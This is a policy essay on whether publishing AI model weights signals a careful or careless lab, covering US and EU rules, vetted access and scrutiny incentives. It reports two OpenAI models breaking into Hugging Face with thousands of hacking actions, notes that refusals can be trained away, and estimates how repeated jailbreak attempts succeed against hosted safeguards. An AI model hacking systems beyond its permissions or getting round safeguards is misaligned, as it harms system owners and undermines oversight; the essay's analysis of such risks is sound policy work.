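Publishing weights also makes responsibility harder to assign. An open model often passes through several rounds of modification by people in different countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult to say who is accountable for any harmful behaviour they could introduce. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises them, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training away refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does it may be breaking other laws but has none of a provider's duties to document or evaluate the altered model.

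Defenders of open weights can reply that closed labs have had serious failures despite controlling their models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that, according to Hugging Face's analysis, the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July carried out 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. OpenAI had those models on its own systems the whole time. Still, OpenAI could stop them, which no lab can do for every copy of a published model.

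Very large models are also easier to control after release than small ones. MacCarthy points out that people mostly get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on rented cloud servers, and that a US ban could cover both. Few people can run K3 at home, so a ban would stop many people from using it, though not a foreign government or a well-funded gang. A ban would do almost nothing to stop people from using a model that runs on a laptop.

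However, the irreversibility of publishing weights matters only in proportion to the harm the model can do. A careful lab could reasonably have published Inkling or Grok 2, because stronger open models were already available. A critic who counts publication against a lab has to show that the model was dangerous enough to make a careful lab hesitate.

### Openness in proportion to the evidence

*Beyond the Binary*, by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that a lab open a model in proportion to how safe it has shown the model to be. Most systems could stay open to everyone. For a model that passes a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, the lab would let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank vets researchers before sharing health data. Other researchers could work with the model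 in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without being able to download the weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds together with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. A lab would then have to make a safety case, a structured argument made up of precise claims about the model, each supported by evidence.

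Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for a common standard with two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4, which it kept closed, as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published, with few constraints, an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks don't match the undisclosed measures behind Anthropic's judgement, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the two companies weren't applying the same test.

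Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI systems into components and show that each has its own spectrum of openness, with its own trade-offs. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a lab is "open". Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights but withheld nearly all the numbers from its worst-case test, so someone who cares about safety evidence would call that release fairly closed.

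The principle seems sound, but it is hard to apply because experts don't agree on where the danger starts. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the National Academies of Sciences and one from the research organisation RAND. The Academies focused on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and treated general language models as a possible future concern. RAND focused on the language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that current systems couldn't automate the whole process. An institute that set its threshold from the first report would probably let through models that one relying on the second would hold back.

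Vetted access also fails if one approved person shares the file. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

For now, most demonstrations of safety come from the labs themselves. Özcan and colleagues praise OpenAI for delaying its open model in 2025 to run more safety tests, but note that the company used its own framework without outside oversight. If "demonstrated safety" means that a lab is satisfied with its own tests, the rule allows almost any release. The rule needs an outside body that can block a release, and the United States has so far chosen not to have one for open models.

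### Openness as a business decision

A lab may also publish weights to make money elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* mentions developers who give a capability away so that third parties will build on it, or to increase demand for something else they sell. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a national version of this in China's free models, which she compares with Huawei's expansion in telecoms. Chinese firms give away the weights, sell the technology around them, and end up with customers who depend on it.

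Nvidia is an American example, since it sells the processors people use to run open models and publishes its own models. MacCarthy writes that it led a campaign for open models with the newly formed Little Tech Association after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones. Mitchell adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented a policy that spared open models. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the policy, but no public record shows what they discussed.

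If all this is right, a release is weak evidence of either virtue or recklessness. But labs with similar incentives behave differently once they have decided to publish. Thinking Machines and Mistral both want businesses to adapt their models. Thinking Machines reported a test on copies of its model with the refusals removed, while Mistral's announcement of Large 4 reported refusal rates for the unaltered model. Their shared business model can't explain that difference, so it deserves attention.

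### The American exemption

American policy now also gives the most capable labs a legal reason to publish. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and it makes no distinction between open and closed models.

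The exemption comes from the framework that the agencies wrote afterwards. Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework's definition of a covered frontier model includes only closed-source ones. Under another clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who gave the same account of the exemption.

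Outsiders can't check the wording because the government won't release it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government responded on 30 October by withholding all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government mainly cited national security and confidentiality.

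The second-hand accounts don't quite match, either. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the review as covering models that "don't release their code", but code is different from weights. It is also unclear how the review treats a model that is hosted first and has its weights published later, as happened with Mistral's Large 4. A lab could perhaps avoid review by promising to publish the weights in a month.

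A lab near the frontier has much to gain from staying outside the review. According to Axios, a company under review would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. MacCarthy explains that this is because any company that doesn't cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention.

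Labs further back gain much less from the exemption, since companies with less advanced systems would probably have escaped the review anyway. That very likely includes Reflection and Thinking Machines. The exemption also came too late to explain why any of the five labs adopted open weights. Reflection committed to them in October 2025, Mistral made its flagship open again that December, and Thinking Machines published Inkling two weeks before the date on the framework. The review wasn't designed with Moonshot in mind either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist's view that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

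The order calls for a test of what models can do, which remains useful after the weights are public because removing a model's refusals doesn't remove its ability to hack. The test is arguably more useful for an open model, which the lab can't fix later. This answers the common defence of the exemption, that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safety features afterwards. MacCarthy's weaker answer is that people can remove safety features from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is true, but it takes more effort.

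The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open models. But a mandatory review would face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech.

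### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act also regulates open models more lightly, but it removes most of that advantage for the most powerful ones. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties and the exception, and the Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk".

| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
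| Technical documentation for regulators, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The last two basic duties still apply to open releases because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. European legislators therefore did not accept published weights as a substitute for disclosure. The exception for documentation is harder to defend on safety grounds. It excuses a lab from telling a hospital or a software company what its model can't do, even though they have to build the safeguards once the lab has none.

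The EU AI Act's exception for open models defines "open" more narrowly than the press does. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview lists conditions that disqualify it, including user-size thresholds and compulsory commercial licences for some uses. Beam and Inkling, under Apache 2.0, should qualify. Mistral's Large 4 probably doesn't, because its licence restricts companies that sell hosting, and K3's licence has a similar problem. A lab can also lose the exception by charging for access, although it may sell optional extras if the model itself remains free.

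The Commission presumes systemic risk once a lab has used 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per active parameter per token. For Beam, that gives 6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Later stages of training also count. Reflection used 10,500 processors for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If each averaged 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, about a quarter of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, Beam's total would reach the threshold. Beam could therefore be above or below it. K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of pretraining, fewer than the 23.8 trillion used for Beam.

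The threshold is a crude measure of danger, and a lab can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The Commission's AI Office has had full powers to enforce these rules only since August 2026. Even if a lab complies fully, outsiders may see little evidence of it, because the technical documentation goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential.

### How a legal advantage weakens the signal

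A legal advantage gives careful and careless labs alike another reason to publish. In the earlier invented figures that favour openness, 60% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones publish weights, so a release doubles the odds that a lab is careful. If an exemption raises both shares by 20 percentage points, to 80% and 50%, a release multiplies those odds by only 1.6.

The exemption from government testing weakens this evidence more if it attracts careless labs more strongly than careful ones. It probably does, since a government tester is more likely to find something embarrassing in a careless lab's models. If the exemption raises the share of labs that publish from 60% to 70% among careful labs and from 30% to 70% among careless ones, outsiders can't learn anything from a release about which kind of lab made it.

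Legal rewards for publishing also weaken a release as evidence against a lab, so a critic who knows about them should hold publication against it less than before. Someone who thinks that 30% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones publish would halve the odds that a lab is careful on seeing a release. If the law raises each figure by 20 percentage points, the release reduces those odds only to five eighths of what they were.

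The American exemption affects only models that the government would otherwise have reviewed. These are the most capable models, whose release matters most, and the exemption makes their release harder to interpret as evidence about a lab's safety practice. The European exception mostly affects smaller models.

Outsiders can learn more from a lab's safety testing when the law doesn't require it, though. No American rule makes Reflection or Thinking Machines test an open model, so a lab that pays for a thorough test is choosing to do what a careless competitor could skip. In Europe, a lab above the threshold may evaluate its model only because the law requires it, so outsiders would learn more from what the lab chooses to publish about the evaluation.

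### Could the lab have kept its safeguards working?

The argument about release depends partly on how much protection the lab would have provided by hosting the model. According to Gray Swan, testers jailbroke GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of single attempts on a chemical weapons test. That rate is low, but if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, someone who tried 50 times would succeed about half the time. If the provider noticed and closed the account after ten tries, the chance would fall to about 13%. Much of the value of hosting therefore comes from the provider monitoring use and closing accounts.

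Labs vary widely in how well they monitor use of their models. A company with a large team reading alerts therefore loses much more oversight by publishing weights than a start-up that seldom looks at its logs. Outsiders usually can't tell the two apart. Labs that host models could help by publishing how many accounts they close for dangerous use and how long those accounts had been active.

Some safeguards can also survive the release of the weights if the lab builds them in early, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. A critic who accuses a lab of abandoning every safeguard needs to check whether it built any into the training data.

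### Do outsiders look?

K3 and R1 support the view that publishing weights brings scrutiny, while Grok 2, with its few thousand downloads a month, supports the sceptics. *Beyond the Binary* also describes a routine automated check, a tool called Guardian that works with Hugging Face and has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. Guardian looks for problems such as backdoors and malicious code, which protects people who install a model, but it isn't meant to test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

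A lab can usually guess how much attention its model will attract. Publishing a leading model invites governments, competitors and security firms to examine it, while a year-old model that needs eight large processors will mostly go unexamined. Under the argument from scrutiny, a lab therefore deserves more credit for releasing a strong model than a weak one. This is a problem for the argument because the strong model could also do more harm.

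Even when outsiders do look, they can only warn current users and influence the lab's next model, because the release has already happened.

### Does the model add risk?

People who think a release is harmless usually compare the model with others that anyone can already download, while those who think it is dangerous compare it with a hosted version of the same model. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same release.

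The image generators that Casper and colleagues mention are the clearest case of open models adding harm. A hosted service can block requests for sexual images of children and report the people who send them, and offenders have turned to modified open models instead. There is no case as clear for weapons. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as proof of safety.

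How reassuring that record is depends on the harm. A pandemic or a long blackout would be hard to miss, so the lack of one is decent evidence that past open models didn't enable one. The record is less reassuring about fraud and small break-ins because, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers struggle to track how people use open models. It is also weak evidence about Large 4 and K3.1 Pro, because most of it comes from much less capable models.

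### Could a careless lab release as cheaply as a careful one?

Publishing weights seems to cost a careless lab less than a careful one. Both lose the same hosting revenue, but the careful lab also pays for tests and outside experts, and delays its release by weeks while competitors release their own models.

On the other hand, hostile scrutiny should do the most harm to a lab with something to hide. Anyone can examine published weights, including competitors and foreign governments, and the lab can't withdraw them if the findings are bad. A lab that expected embarrassing findings would do better to keep its model behind an API, where it can patch faults quietly.

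An invented example shows how large that penalty has to be. Suppose publishing is worth 10 units to either lab. The careful lab spends 1 unit on tests and fixes what it finds, which leaves a 10% chance that outsiders discover something damaging. The careless lab spends nothing on tests and has a 50% chance.

| Loss if outsiders find something damaging | Careful lab's expected gain from publishing | Careless lab's expected gain |
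|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 5 | −10 |

With a loss of 1, a careless lab does better than a careful one. With a loss of 5 it does worse, but both labs still publish, so outsiders can't tell from the release which kind of lab it came from. The careless lab decides not to publish only when the loss exceeds 20, twice the value of publishing. If a legal exemption raises the value of publishing to 15, the loss has to exceed 30.

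Most labs seem to lose much less than that. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index and still expected more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Some findings may even attract customers, since Mistral advertises how good Large 4 is at cybersecurity. Moonshot did cut its next model's hacking ability, which fits the idea that scrutiny can hurt, though the threat of American sanctions may also explain the cut.

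A deeper problem with relying on scrutiny is that a possible loss deters only a lab that expects it. A careless lab, by definition, hasn't found out what its model can do, and may sincerely believe that the model is fine. Scrutiny therefore deters a lab that conceals a known fault more than one that never looked. Suppose the careless lab in the example wrongly puts its own chance of a damaging finding at 10%. It will then publish whenever the loss is below 100, while the careful lab, which has paid for its tests, will publish only when the loss is below 90.
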